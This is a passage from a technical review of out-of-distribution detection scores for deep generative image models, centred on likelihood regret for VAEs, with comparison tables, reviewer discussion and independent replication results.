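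The Glow model that Xiao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 gives averages of 2.65 bits per dimension (BPD) on SVHN and 4.05 on CIFAR-10. If a compressor needed 3.0 BPD for SVHN and 5.0 for CIFAR-10, subtracting these from the model's values would give scores of −0.35 and −0.95. SVHN would then be rated more out-of-distribution, even though its likelihood is higher.

The score needs no extra training and has no parameter to tune, but its result depends on the compressor and the size of the model. For a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000, but on CIFAR-10/SVHN JPEG2000 did best, at 0.974. A smaller Glow reached only 0.765 on CIFAR-10/SVHN, compared with 0.950 for the full one. Serrà and colleagues are inconsistent about which compressor produced the 0.950, naming PNG in some places and FLIF in others.

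Subtracting complexity raises the scores of simple images relative to complex ones, so it helps when the out-of-distribution images are simple and hurts when they are complex. For example, likelihood normally detects CIFAR-10 images well when the model is trained on SVHN. Xiao and colleagues tested the corrected score in this setting with Glow, and its AUROC was 0.518 because the correction removed the useful evidence in the low likelihood of CIFAR-10 images.

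### Why both ratios weaken on VAEs

Ren et al. and Serrà et al. tested their image scores on autoregressive models and flows. The balance between the likelihood and the reference is different for a VAE, because its average likelihoods for different datasets are closer together.

With input complexity, two datasets' average scores differ by their difference in BPD minus their difference in file length. In the CIFAR-10 models of Xiao and colleagues, noise averages 1.86 BPD more than CIFAR-10 under the VAE, 5.33 more under Glow and 6.6 more under PixelCNN. Independent noise takes about 8 bits per value in any lossless format, and PNG is unlikely to store CIFAR-10 photographs in fewer than the 3.57 bits that PixelCNN needs, so the file lengths differ by at most about 4.4 bits per value. That is too small to reverse the ranking under Glow or PixelCNN, but the difference can easily exceed 1.86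 and make noise look more familiar than photographs under the VAE.

The same narrow range helps with simple out-of-distribution images. SVHN's BPD is lower than CIFAR-10's by 0.49 under the VAE and by 1.40 under Glow, so a smaller difference in file length corrects the VAE. On a VAE, input complexity therefore behaves much like a detector of simple images. It flags digits and blank images but passes noise, as Xiao and colleagues found.

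Part of the failure on noise may be an artefact, because the VAE's average of 5.98 BPD on noise is, as noted earlier, too low for independent pixel values. If the true figure were at least 8, noise would score close to 0 or higher, and CIFAR-10 would score below 0 provided the VAE encoded it in fewer bits than PNG. The CIFAR-10 VAE figures may be in nats per pixel value, in which case 5.98 would be 8.63 bits and 4.12 would be 5.94, and subtracting file lengths in bits would have mixed two units. Xiao and colleagues do not give enough detail to check this. A units error would not explain all of the failures. Their Fashion-MNIST VAE averages 8.89 BPD on noise, which is a possible value, yet the PNG version had an AUROC of only 0.453 there, while the JPEG2000 version was perfect.

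The background ratio weakens with a VAE for a different reason. It depends on how much better the main model predicts individual pixels than the background model does. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from its neighbours, so corrupting the training data changes those predictions directly. A VAE has to produce the whole image from a short code. Xiao and colleagues argue that this bottleneck smooths out the background and so reduces the contrast between the two models, but they do not measure that contrast.

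### Distance from the average likelihood

The next score uses a single number as its reference. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned the idea of a typical set into a test for a batch of $M$ inputs. The test computes how far the batch's average negative log-likelihood lies from the training average:

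$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p_\theta(x_m) - \hat H\right|, \qquad \hat H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log p_\theta(x_n^{\mathrm{train}}).$$

The test flags the batch if $\hat\epsilon$ exceeds a threshold, which is the 99th percentile of $\hat\epsilon$ over 50 batches of size $M$ drawn at random from held-out in-distribution images. Because of the absolute value, unusually high likelihood counts as evidence that the batch is out of distribution, just as low likelihood does.

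Averaging over a batch makes a small shift easier to detect. Suppose both datasets have Gaussian log-likelihoods with the same spread, and the foreign mean lies 1.5 standard deviations above the familiar one. A single foreign image exceeds the 99% threshold about 14% of the time. With ten images, the spread of the average shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, and the test flags about 98% of foreign batches. Experiments with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave similar results. The test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all SVHN batches of ten, while wrongly flagging 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

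The test can use $M = 1$. Serrà and colleagues tried a similar two-sided score on single images with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and got AUROCs of 0.845 for SVHN and 0.458 for CelebA. Single-image typicality therefore detects SVHN much better than raw likelihood does, but it does not help with CelebA.

The test fails at any batch size when another dataset has the same average likelihood as the training data. A PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST gives notMNIST letters almost exactly the same distribution of likelihoods as clothes, and the test flagged only 1% of letter batches even with 25 images in each. A Glow trained on CelebA had the same problem with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that the likelihood distribution has a more fundamental limit than the 2018 reversal suggested, because in these cases it does not help to flag likelihoods that are too high as well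 as those that are too low.

The test's reference value also differs slightly from the theory. A model's typical set depends on the model's own entropy, which one would estimate from images that the model generates. When Nalisnick and colleagues did this with a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, the test failed to detect notMNIST at all. It flagged every batch of 25 when they used the training set's average likelihood instead. In practice, the test checks whether inputs have the same likelihoods as the training images, and a model that fits its data imperfectly can give its own samples quite different likelihoods.

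### Disagreement within an ensemble

Choi and colleagues use other training runs of the same model as their reference. They train five models with different random starting weights and compute the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), which subtracts the variance of the five log-likelihoods from their mean:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right].$$

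Low values suggest that the input is out-of-distribution. The reasoning is that the training data constrain the likelihoods of in-distribution images, so the models should assign them similar likelihoods, but don't constrain the likelihoods of out-of-distribution images.

The small Glow from the 2018 experiments gives CIFAR-10 images an average log-likelihood of about −7,400 nats and SVHN images about −5,100. If five such models' log-likelihoods for a CIFAR-10 image have a standard deviation of 10 nats, its WAIC is −7,500. An SVHN image scores lower than that only if its standard deviation is more than about 49 nats. With a standard deviation of 60 its WAIC is −8,700, but with 30 it is −6,000, which wrongly ranks the SVHN image above the CIFAR-10 image.

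The WAIC ranking also depends on the unit of the log-likelihood, because changing the unit scales the mean linearly but the variance quadratically. In BPD, a standard deviation of 60 nats becomes 0.028, and the variance is less than 0.001. The same two images then have WAICs of about −3.5 and −2.4, and the ranking is wrong again. This makes WAIC hard to interpret as a general measure of typicality.

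Choi and colleagues themselves argue that WAIC should not work. They fitted ensembles of Gaussians to samples from a Gaussian, and WAIC still fell steadily with distance from the centre, so the centre scored as the most familiar point even though it is atypical. They were surprised when their five Glows trained on CIFAR-10 separated it perfectly from SVHN, and from CelebA with an AUROC of 0.997. They attribute this to the distance of the codes from the origin, which varied more from model to model for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10.

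Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the SVHN result. With five of their own Glows, the WAIC scores of SVHN overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 or exceeded them. They switched the optimiser and added early stopping to match the original set-up more closely, but neither change helped. Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.221 on Fashion-MNIST/MNIST, where Choi and colleagues had reported 0.766 with VAEs. These two results come from different kinds of model, but the score seems to depend on details of training that nobody has identified. The score also fails whenever all five models make the same mistake. The earlier finding that averaging five Glows left the SVHN gap almost unchanged suggests that this happens often.

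### The best score an image could receive

The correction by Chauhan and colleagues is the closest relative of likelihood regret among these scores, although it involves no re-fitting of any network. They ask what log-likelihood the decoder's output distribution would give the image if the decoder reproduced it perfectly, and subtract that value:

$$\log p^c_\theta(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p(x;\lambda^*), \qquad \lambda^* = \arg\max_\lambda \log p(x;\lambda).$$

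Here $\lambda$ denotes the decoder's output parameters, one per pixel value, and $\lambda^*$ is the best possible choice for this image. The negative of the corrected likelihood measures how far the model falls short of the best case for this one image.

For example, suppose a mostly black image has a log-likelihood of −100 under a Bernoulli decoder and a mid-grey one has −750. Perfect reconstruction would give them 0 and −710. Subtracting these values leaves −100 and −40, so the grey image, which the model reconstructs better, now scores as more in-distribution.

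Regret also compares the ELBO with a best case, but it allows only the code to change and keeps the trained decoder. For one image, the quantities stand in a fixed order:

$$\mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\phi^*) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\hat\tau(x)) \;\le\; \log p_{\theta^*}(x) \;\le\; \log p(x;\lambda^*).$$

Likelihood regret is the distance between the first two terms, and the correction of Chauhan and colleagues is the distance between the last two. These two distances and the approximation gap add up to the trained VAE's total shortfall from a perfect reconstruction. Regret therefore measures the loss due to the encoder, while the corrected likelihood mostly measures the loss due to the decoder and prior.

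The best case on the right takes very little computation because the pixels are independent. For a Bernoulli decoder it has a formula. For the continuous Bernoulli, Chauhan and colleagues find each $\lambda_i^*$ with a small numerical search over one parameter. Since an 8-bit image has only 256 possible intensities, a program could compute these values once and then look them up.

A categorical decoder needs a different reference, because its best possible log-likelihood is always 0 and subtracting it would change nothing. Chauhan and colleagues instead average the probability that the trained decoder gives to the correct value on training images, separately for each intensity and colour channel. For each pixel of the test image, they subtract the logarithm of the average for that pixel's intensity and channel.

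Their full method also stretches the contrast of each image so that its 5th percentile of intensity becomes black and its 95th becomes white. They stretch the training images too, so an existing VAE needs retraining to get the full benefit. Scoring an image takes a single pass through the VAE, which they report is 50 to 100 times faster than computing likelihood regret.

The correction depends only on how often each intensity occurs in each channel, not on where it occurs. Two images with the same histogram therefore get the same correction and keep their original order, even if one is smooth and the other is rough. Models that give high likelihood to smooth images will still do so after the correction. This may be why the correction worked so well on clothes and digits but left CIFAR-10 models as poor detectors.

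### Levels of a hierarchical VAE

The previous section compared regret with the score by Havtorn and colleagues, which needs a VAE with several layers of codes, $z_1$ nearest the image up to $z_T$ at the top. If the model fills in the lowest $k$ layers itself, Li and colleagues write the score as

$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(z_{\le k}|z_{>k})\,q_\phi(z_{>k}|x)}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x|z)\,p_\theta(z_{>k})}{q_\phi(z_{>k}|x)}\right].$$

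For a familiar image, the upper layers should contain enough information to predict plausible details, so the difference is small. The difference is large for an unfamiliar image because the model fills in the wrong details. Unlike regret, which replaces the encoder's code with a better one, this ratio uses a worse one.

The designer has to choose $k$ before testing. An adaptive successor combines evidence from several layers instead of relying on one choice. Both versions depend on the upper layers carrying information that distinguishes the training data. If they carry very little, the model fills in poor details for familiar images too. The ratio also discards the likelihood even where it is useful. Li and colleagues find that the ratio does worse than plain likelihood on the reversed test, SVHN/CIFAR-10, where regret also does worse than likelihood.

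### Noise in proportion to unfamiliarity

Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), a 2026 method by Kim and Yoon, corrects the input instead of the score. Kim and Yoon found that adding faint noise to SVHN images removes the reversal under Glow. In practice, it is not known in advance which images are foreign, so SPEM estimates how familiar each image looks and adds more noise to the less familiar ones.

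A fixed neural network, already trained on a large image collection such as ImageNet, converts every training image into a list of features, and the method stores these lists in a memory bank. For a test image $x$, let $c$ be the highest cosine similarity between its features and any stored list, so that $c = 1$ means an exact match in direction. The method then computes the flow's likelihood for

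$$x' = x + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0,\,((1-c)\,\alpha)^2 I\right),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall strength of the noise. With $\alpha = 0.05$, an image with a similarity of 0.9 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, and one with a similarity of 0.6 receives 0.02. Low likelihood then suggests that the image is foreign, as in the original approach.

Kim and Yoon derive a condition under which the noise is guaranteed to improve the average gap between ID and OOD data. The increase in the OOD data's entropy must exceed the sum of the OOD data's divergence from the model and any loss the weaker noise causes on the ID data. They report that SPEM gives the expected order on ten ID/OOD pairs, including some that plain likelihood already handled well.

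One of Kim and Yoon's experiments casts doubt on the role of the flow. They removed the image and gave the flow only the noise, with its strength still set by the similarity. This version performed about as well as SPEM. They take this as evidence that entropy, not image content, governs the likelihood ordering. But the likelihood of pure noise can depend on the test image only through $c$, so all the detection in that experiment must come from the pretrained features, and the flow only converts the similarity into another number. Comparing SPEM with the similarity alone would test whether the flow improves detection.

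SPEM therefore fails when the pretrained network gives foreign images features similar to those of training images, or when the network was pretrained on images very unlike the data at hand, as might happen with medical scans. It also uses outside images, which the other scores need only if their designers tune them on foreign data, so it is less directly comparable to likelihood regret, which uses only the trained VAE.

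### Training and running costs

| Score | Reference | Extra training | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood regret | Same VAE with a code re-fitted to the image | None | Two likelihood estimates and 100–300 gradient steps |
| Background ratio | Model of corrupted training data | A second model, plus tuning | Two likelihoods |
| Input complexity | Lossless compressor | None | One likelihood and one file compression |
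| Typicality test | Average likelihood of the training set | None | One likelihood, but works best on batches |
| WAIC | Other training runs | Usually four more models | Five likelihoods |
| Bias correction | Perfect or usual reconstruction of each pixel | None, or retraining on contrast-stretched images | One likelihood and a table lookup |
| Hierarchical ratio | Same model without the encoder's lower layers | Needs a hierarchical VAE | Two bounds |
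| SPEM | Features of the training images | None, but needs a pretrained network | One pass through that network, a search of the memory bank and one likelihood |

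## Results in the original paper

Xiao and colleagues tested likelihood regret on small VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN, and compared it with plain likelihood and four corrected scores. The version that refits the encoder's weights, $\mathrm{LR}_E$, had an AUROC of at least 0.691 on all 19 ID/OOD pairs in their tables. Likelihood and the four corrected scores each fell below 0.15 on at least one pair. Regret was not the best score on every pair, and its lowest AUROCs were on photographs that resemble the training set.

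### The models and the rival scores

Each VAE has four convolutional layers in the encoder, a 100-dimensional code and four layers in the decoder. Xiao and colleagues trained the Fashion-MNIST model for 100 passes through its training set and the CIFAR-10 model, which has twice as many channels in its hidden layers, for 200. For each pair of datasets, they scored 5,000 random images from each, using official test images where available.

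The previous section described three of the four competing scores: input complexity with PNG files, input complexity with JPEG2000 files, and the likelihood ratio with a background model. The fourth, latent Mahalanobis distance, is the sum of the reconstruction error and the distance from the image's code to the average code of the training images, adjusted for how widely the codes spread in each direction. Xiao and colleagues divided each of the two by its standard deviation on validation images to put them on the same scale.

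The choice of settings could have helped or hurt the competing methods. For the background ratio, Xiao and colleagues tried corrupting 10%, 20% and 30% of the pixels and kept the rate that worked best, which was 30% for Fashion-MNIST and 20% for CIFAR-10. They do not say which images they used to choose the rate, and using the test images would have inflated this method's scores. For input complexity, they left out FLIF, the compressor with which Serrà and colleagues got their best Fashion-MNIST/MNIST result.

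### Two sets of figures for the main pairs

The paper gives two slightly different AUROCs for each of the two best-known pairs, one with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves from a preliminary test and one in the main results table.

| ID/OOD pair | Score | ROC figure | Main table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST/MNIST | Likelihood | 0.165 | 0.201 |
| Fashion-MNIST/MNIST | Regret ($\mathrm{LR}_E$ in the table) | 0.999 | 0.988 |
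| CIFAR-10/SVHN | Likelihood | 0.161 | 0.193 |
| CIFAR-10/SVHN | Regret ($\mathrm{LR}_E$ in the table) | 0.876 | 0.875 |

The preliminary test used 1,000 random images from each dataset instead of 5,000, which would explain only part of the differences of 0.036 and 0.032 in the two likelihood figures, because the sampling error of an AUROC near 0.2 is about 0.01 at that sample size. The rest could come from using a separately trained VAE. When Xiao and colleagues trained Fashion-MNIST models of five different sizes, the likelihood's AUROC against MNIST ranged from 0.110 to 0.237, with no steady trend.

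The original paper reports no repeated runs of the same model, so small differences between scores in its tables mean little. Li and colleagues later ran likelihood regret five times with a different VAE and reported AUROCs of 0.967 on Fashion-MNIST/MNIST and 0.855 on CIFAR-10/SVHN.

### Results on 19 pairs

The table below lists both versions of regret, plain likelihood, and the best and worst of the four competing scores on each pair. "PNG" and "JPEG2000" stand for input complexity with that compressor, "ratio" for the background ratio, and "distance" for latent Mahalanobis distance.

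| Trained on | Tested on | $\mathrm{LR}_E$ | $\mathrm{LR}_Z$ | Likelihood | Best rival | Worst rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.988 | 0.967 | 0.201 | 0.946 (PNG) | 0.553 (JPEG2000) |
| Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.999 (JPEG2000) | 0.907 (PNG) |
| Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 (JPEG2000) | 0.785 (ratio) |
| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | 0.994 | 0.983 | 0.731 | 0.983 (ratio) | 0.599 (JPEG2000) |
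| Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 0.999 | 1 | 0.943 | 0.998 (distance) | 0.923 (PNG) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 1 | 0.963 | 1 | 1 (all except PNG) | 0.453 (PNG) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Constant | 1 | 1 | 0.928 | 1 (PNG, JPEG2000) | 0.775 (ratio) |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.008 | 0.994 (PNG) | 0.027 (distance) |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.991 | 0.963 | 0.074 | 0.992 (PNG) | 0.183 (distance) |
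| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.875 | 0.843 | 0.193 | 0.912 (PNG) | 0.265 (ratio) |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.691 | 0.640 | 0.494 | 0.632 (ratio) | 0.315 (JPEG2000) |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.714 | 0.690 | 0.465 | 0.641 (PNG) | 0.447 (ratio) |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.994 | 0.922 | 1 | 1 (ratio) | 0.032 (PNG) |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant | 0.974 | 0.924 | 0.258 | 1 (PNG, JPEG2000) | 0.431 (distance) |
| SVHN | MNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (all) | 1 (all) |
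| SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 1 (PNG, JPEG2000) | 0.928 (ratio) |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.924 | 0.842 | 0.982 | 0.955 (distance) | 0.524 (PNG) |
| SVHN | Noise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (ratio, distance) | 0.105 (JPEG2000) |
| SVHN | Constant | 1 | 1 | 0.213 | 1 (PNG, JPEG2000) | 0.136 (ratio) |

Compared with likelihood and the four other scores, $\mathrm{LR}_E$ has the highest AUROC on six pairs, ties for the highest on seven and is below the best on six. Its largest gap to the best score is 0.058, on SVHN/CIFAR-10. The main argument for regret is therefore its consistency. A designer who cannot predict which out-of-distribution images will appear has good reason to prefer a score that is slightly worse on some pairs to one that ranks a whole dataset backwards.

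Each competing score fails in a consistent way. Input complexity fails on noise when the VAE is trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN. The background ratio does badly on constant images in all three models and has an AUROC of 0.265 on CIFAR-10/SVHN. Mahalanobis distance works well with the Fashion-MNIST model, where its lowest AUROC is 0.877, but with the CIFAR-10 model it rates most images of digits and clothes as more in-distribution than CIFAR-10 photographs.

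How much these collapses matter depends on the images a system is likely to receive. Input complexity with PNG performs close to regret on most of the CIFAR-10 pairs, and among these pairs it fails completely only on synthetic noise. That failure may be partly due to the suspicious noise likelihoods discussed earlier. Without the noise pair, regret would have a clearly higher AUROC than PNG only on LSUN and CelebA, by about 0.07 on each. But PNG also does poorly on some real images, with an AUROC of 0.708 on Fashion-MNIST/KMNIST and 0.524 on SVHN/CIFAR-10.

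$\mathrm{LR}_Z$, which re-fits only the code's mean and variance, also avoids the collapses but usually does worse than $\mathrm{LR}_E$. The gap is at most 0.03 on the Fashion-MNIST model, apart from noise, and reaches 0.082 on SVHN/CIFAR-10.

### False alarms

Xiao and colleagues also report the share of ID images that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 80% of the OOD images. Lower is better on this measure, and differences that look small in AUROC are easier to see with it.

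| ID/OOD pair | $\mathrm{LR}_E$ | Likelihood | PNG | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST/MNIST | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Fashion-MNIST/KMNIST | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10/SVHN | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10/LSUN | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10/CelebA | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10/Noise | 0.02 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |

On CIFAR-10/SVHN, regret's AUROC is only 0.037 lower than PNG's, but regret raises more than three times as many false alarms at this threshold. PNG also scores higher there on a third measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, at 0.922 against 0.841. Precision is the share of flagged images that are foreign, and recall is the share of foreign images the detector flags.

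Likelihood regret raises fewer false alarms on LSUN and CelebA than the other scores tested, but it still raises too many for most uses. If one image in a thousand were a CelebA face and the rest were CIFAR-10 photographs, the detector would raise about 460 false alarms for every face it caught.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the difficulty of LSUN and CelebA to texture. The scenes and faces in these datasets resemble CIFAR-10 photographs in their fine detail, so a model trained without class labels has little basis for telling them apart. This fits earlier evidence that generative models mostly capture local pixel statistics. It also means that regret works best when the out-of-distribution images look least like the training set, which is when a person would also find the task easiest.

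### When likelihood was already right

On SVHN/CIFAR-10, likelihood regret ($\mathrm{LR}_E$) scores 0.924, below likelihood's 0.982. Mahalanobis distance (0.955) and the background ratio (0.936) also score below likelihood but above regret. Input complexity scores 0.608 with JPEG2000 and 0.524 with PNG.

Likelihood also separates Fashion-MNIST from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10 from noise perfectly, while $\mathrm{LR}_E$ has AUROCs of 0.997 and 0.994.

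### Changing the weight on the KL penalty

Many VAEs in use are β-VAEs, which multiply the KL penalty in the ELBO by a constant β during training. Setting β below 1 usually improves the generated images, while setting it above 1 encourages disentangled codes, in which separate dimensions represent separate features of the image. Xiao and colleagues trained models with four values of β and measured the AUROC of $\mathrm{LR}_E$. The column for β = 1 repeats the standard model's results.

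| ID/OOD pair | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST/MNIST | 0.988 | 0.948 | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.966 |
| Fashion-MNIST/KMNIST | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.952 |
| CIFAR-10/SVHN | 0.847 | 0.835 | 0.875 | 0.866 | 0.873 |
| CIFAR-10/LSUN | 0.645 | 0.655 | 0.691 | 0.654 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-10/CelebA | 0.709 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.706 |
| CIFAR-10/Constant | 0.964 | 0.947 | 0.974 | 0.962 | 0.954 |

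A hundredfold change in β shifts each of these AUROCs by at most 0.05, with no clear trend. Variation between training runs could explain most of these differences.

The result is harder to interpret because the paper does not specify whether re-fitting maximised the ordinary ELBO or the β-weighted one. Take the one-pixel VAE from earlier sections, with the same decoder, and train its encoder with β = 10. For an input of 4, the encoder learns to output a mean of 4/11, or about 0.36, while the best mean under the ordinary ELBO is 2. Re-fitting with the ordinary ELBO would then gain about 2.8 nats on a familiar input, while re-fitting with the weighted ELBO would gain nothing. The AUROCs are stable, so either Xiao and colleagues used the weighted version or this extra regret is similar enough across images not to change their ranking.

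### Changing the size of the model

A larger encoder could fit any single image more easily and so give every image a high regret. To test this, Xiao and colleagues multiplied the number of channels in the convolutional layers by factors from a quarter to four. For the CIFAR-10 model, the resulting encoders range from roughly 250,000 weights to nearly 14 million.

| ID/OOD pair | ¼× | ½× | 1× | 2× | 4× |
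|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST/MNIST | 0.966 | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.975 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10/SVHN | 0.868 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.814 | 0.790 |
| CIFAR-10/LSUN | 0.641 | 0.652 | 0.691 | 0.635 | 0.611 |
| CIFAR-10/CelebA | 0.706 | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.793 | 0.753 |
| CIFAR-10/Constant | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.974 | 0.989 | 0.962 |

Model size hardly affects the Fashion-MNIST results. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC against SVHN stays level up to the standard size and then falls as the models overfit. Xiao and colleagues call the drop slight, but the share of CIFAR-10/SVHN image pairs that the score ranks in the wrong order rises from 12.5% to 21%. Against CelebA, the two largest models do better than the standard one. No single size is best for both, and someone with only CIFAR-10 images could not tell which to choose.

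Regret remains far better than likelihood on CIFAR-10/SVHN in all nine CIFAR-10 models from the two tests. The likelihood's AUROC stays between 0.153 and 0.203. Regret's AUROC stays below the 0.912 that input complexity with PNG achieved on the standard model, although Xiao and colleagues did not rerun input complexity on the other models.

### What the reviewers asked for

In the summary published with the decision to accept the paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the meta-reviewer noted that Xiao and colleagues do not analyze why likelihood regret works or when it might fail. The meta-reviewer did not think the paper needed this analysis, but wrote that without it the experiments would have to be convincing on their own.

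Three of the four reviewers questioned the restriction to VAEs. Reviewer 2 thought it unfair to test input complexity and the background ratio only on VAEs, because their inventors had designed and tested them on other models. A researcher who can use any generative model could not tell from this comparison which combination of model and score works best. Reviewer 3 pointed out that classifier-based detectors seem to work better, and Reviewer 4 asked whether the results would hold for data other than images.

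In their reply, Xiao and colleagues argued that many deployed systems learn from unlabelled data, which rules out a classifier, and that a system that already contains a VAE should be able to use it to detect out-of-distribution inputs without training a second generative model. This justifies the comparison for someone who already has a VAE, but not for a researcher who is free to choose a method. They also added first tests of regret on Glow and PixelCNN, which Reviewer 2 welcomed but found rushed.

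The published supplement includes tests of one rival method, input complexity, on Glow, the kind of model it was originally used with. Besides the SVHN/CIFAR-10 run described earlier, input complexity had an AUROC of 0.633 with a Glow trained on MNIST and tested on Fashion-MNIST.

To answer Reviewer 4, Xiao and colleagues trained a VAE on the bacterial DNA sequences of Ren and colleagues. Regret detected the new classes of bacteria with an AUROC of 0.745, compared with 0.538 for the VAE's likelihood. Ren and colleagues had reached 0.732 with their background ratio on an autoregressive model. This is the original work's only result on data other than images. Xiao and colleagues gave no details of the VAE or the re-fitting in their reply.

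Reviewer 3 asked for two harder image tests. One was MNIST digits against handwritten letters from a dataset called EMNIST, where regret had an AUROC of 0.963 and likelihood 0.781. The other was CIFAR-10/CIFAR-100, two collections of very similar photographs with different classes:

| Score | AUROC on CIFAR-10/CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| Likelihood regret | 0.582 |
| Background ratio | 0.564 |
| Input complexity | 0.535 |
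| Likelihood | 0.489 |

Likelihood regret has the highest score for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, but 0.582 is not far above chance. Reviewer 3 called the figure "a bit disappointing" and noted that classifier-based methods reach about 0.9 on this pair. Those methods use CIFAR-10's class labels to learn which differences between photographs matter. A VAE is trained without labels, and its encoder probably handles a CIFAR-100 photograph about as well as a new one from CIFAR-10.

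The published results tables include neither the EMNIST letters test nor the CIFAR-100 test. Xiao and colleagues leave the results for VAEs trained on MNIST out of the supplement because, they write, every method works almost perfectly on them. The likelihood's AUROC of 0.781 on EMNIST letters contradicts this. The omission of CIFAR-100 matters more, because the AUROC of $\mathrm{LR}_E$ on that test was the lowest they had measured for it on a VAE.

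Reviewer 3 also objected to calling 0.875 on CIFAR-10/SVHN close to the optimal value of 1, since one pair in eight is still in the wrong order. The description remains in the published paper. The reviewer ran the demonstration code and found two typos, then got a missing-file error after the program had scored the ID images. Xiao and colleagues promised to fix these errors. After reading the reply, Reviewers 2 and 3 both raised their scores from 6 to 7 but still wanted a fuller study of other generative models.

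## Independent comparisons and the limits of the benchmarks

Other researchers have reproduced likelihood regret's results on the two best-known dataset pairs but also found a pair on which it fails. Li and colleagues ran the method five times on each of ten pairs. When they trained the VAE on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10, the AUROC against SVHN was 0.349, worse than random guessing.

### Five runs on ten pairs

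Li and colleagues used a VAE with a 200-dimensional code and three convolutional layers in each network. Its decoder models each pixel value with a mixture of logistic distributions, whereas Xiao and colleagues used a categorical distribution. Five of the ten dataset pairs are "hard" ones, for which likelihood is usually higher on the out-of-distribution dataset. The other five are the same pairs with the datasets swapped.

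| ID/OOD pair | Likelihood | Regret | Input complexity (PNG) | Background ratio | Resultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10/SVHN | 0.249 | 0.855 | 0.757 | 0.298 | 0.945 |
| Fashion-MNIST/MNIST | 0.235 | 0.967 | 0.990 | 0.961 | 0.992 |
| CelebA/CIFAR-10 | 0.278 | 0.705 | 0.759 | 0.678 | 0.756 |
| CelebA/CIFAR-100 | 0.331 | 0.677 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.755 |
| CIFAR-100/SVHN | 0.077 | 0.349 | 0.732 | 0.246 | 0.883 |
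| SVHN/CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.948 | 0.993 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| MNIST/Fashion-MNIST | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10/CelebA | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.507 | 0.703 | 0.712 |
| CIFAR-100/CelebA | 0.582 | 0.528 | 0.499 | 0.647 | 0.748 |
| SVHN/CIFAR-100 | 0.999 | 0.931 | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.999 |

Resultant is the method that Li and colleagues propose.

The failure on CIFAR-100/SVHN weakens the main argument for regret, its consistency across dataset pairs. Xiao and colleagues never trained a VAE on CIFAR-100. The error bar over the five runs is ±0.02, so an unlucky random start does not explain the failure. But all five runs used the same architecture and training recipe, so the result does not establish how often regret fails in this way.

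Li and colleagues do not analyse the drop from 0.855 to 0.349. Two causes seem plausible. CIFAR-100 has as many training photographs as CIFAR-10 but only 500 per class, so the encoder may encode new CIFAR-100 photographs less accurately, which would raise their regret. Alternatively, training on more varied images may make the encoder better at handling house numbers, which would lower the regret of those images. Comparing each dataset's average regret under both models would distinguish these causes, but the paper reports only AUROCs. In either case, a designer with only CIFAR-100 images would have had no warning of the drop.

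Regret also does worse than likelihood on CIFAR-100/CelebA (0.528 against 0.582) and on both pairs with an SVHN-trained model. Input complexity beats regret on six of the ten pairs and never falls below 0.499. This reverses the original comparison, where regret was consistent and input complexity did very badly in some tests. The difference arises partly because these ten pairs leave out synthetic noise, on which input complexity originally did worst.

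The results for input complexity also differ between the two sets of experiments. With PNG compression, its AUROC on SVHN/CIFAR-10 was 0.524 in the original paper and 0.993 in the rerun. On CIFAR-10/SVHN, it was 0.912 in the original and 0.757 in the rerun. The different decoders could explain this, because the correction depends on the exact size of the likelihoods. The AUROC of likelihood regret changed by only about 0.02 on each pair.

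### Incremental effectiveness

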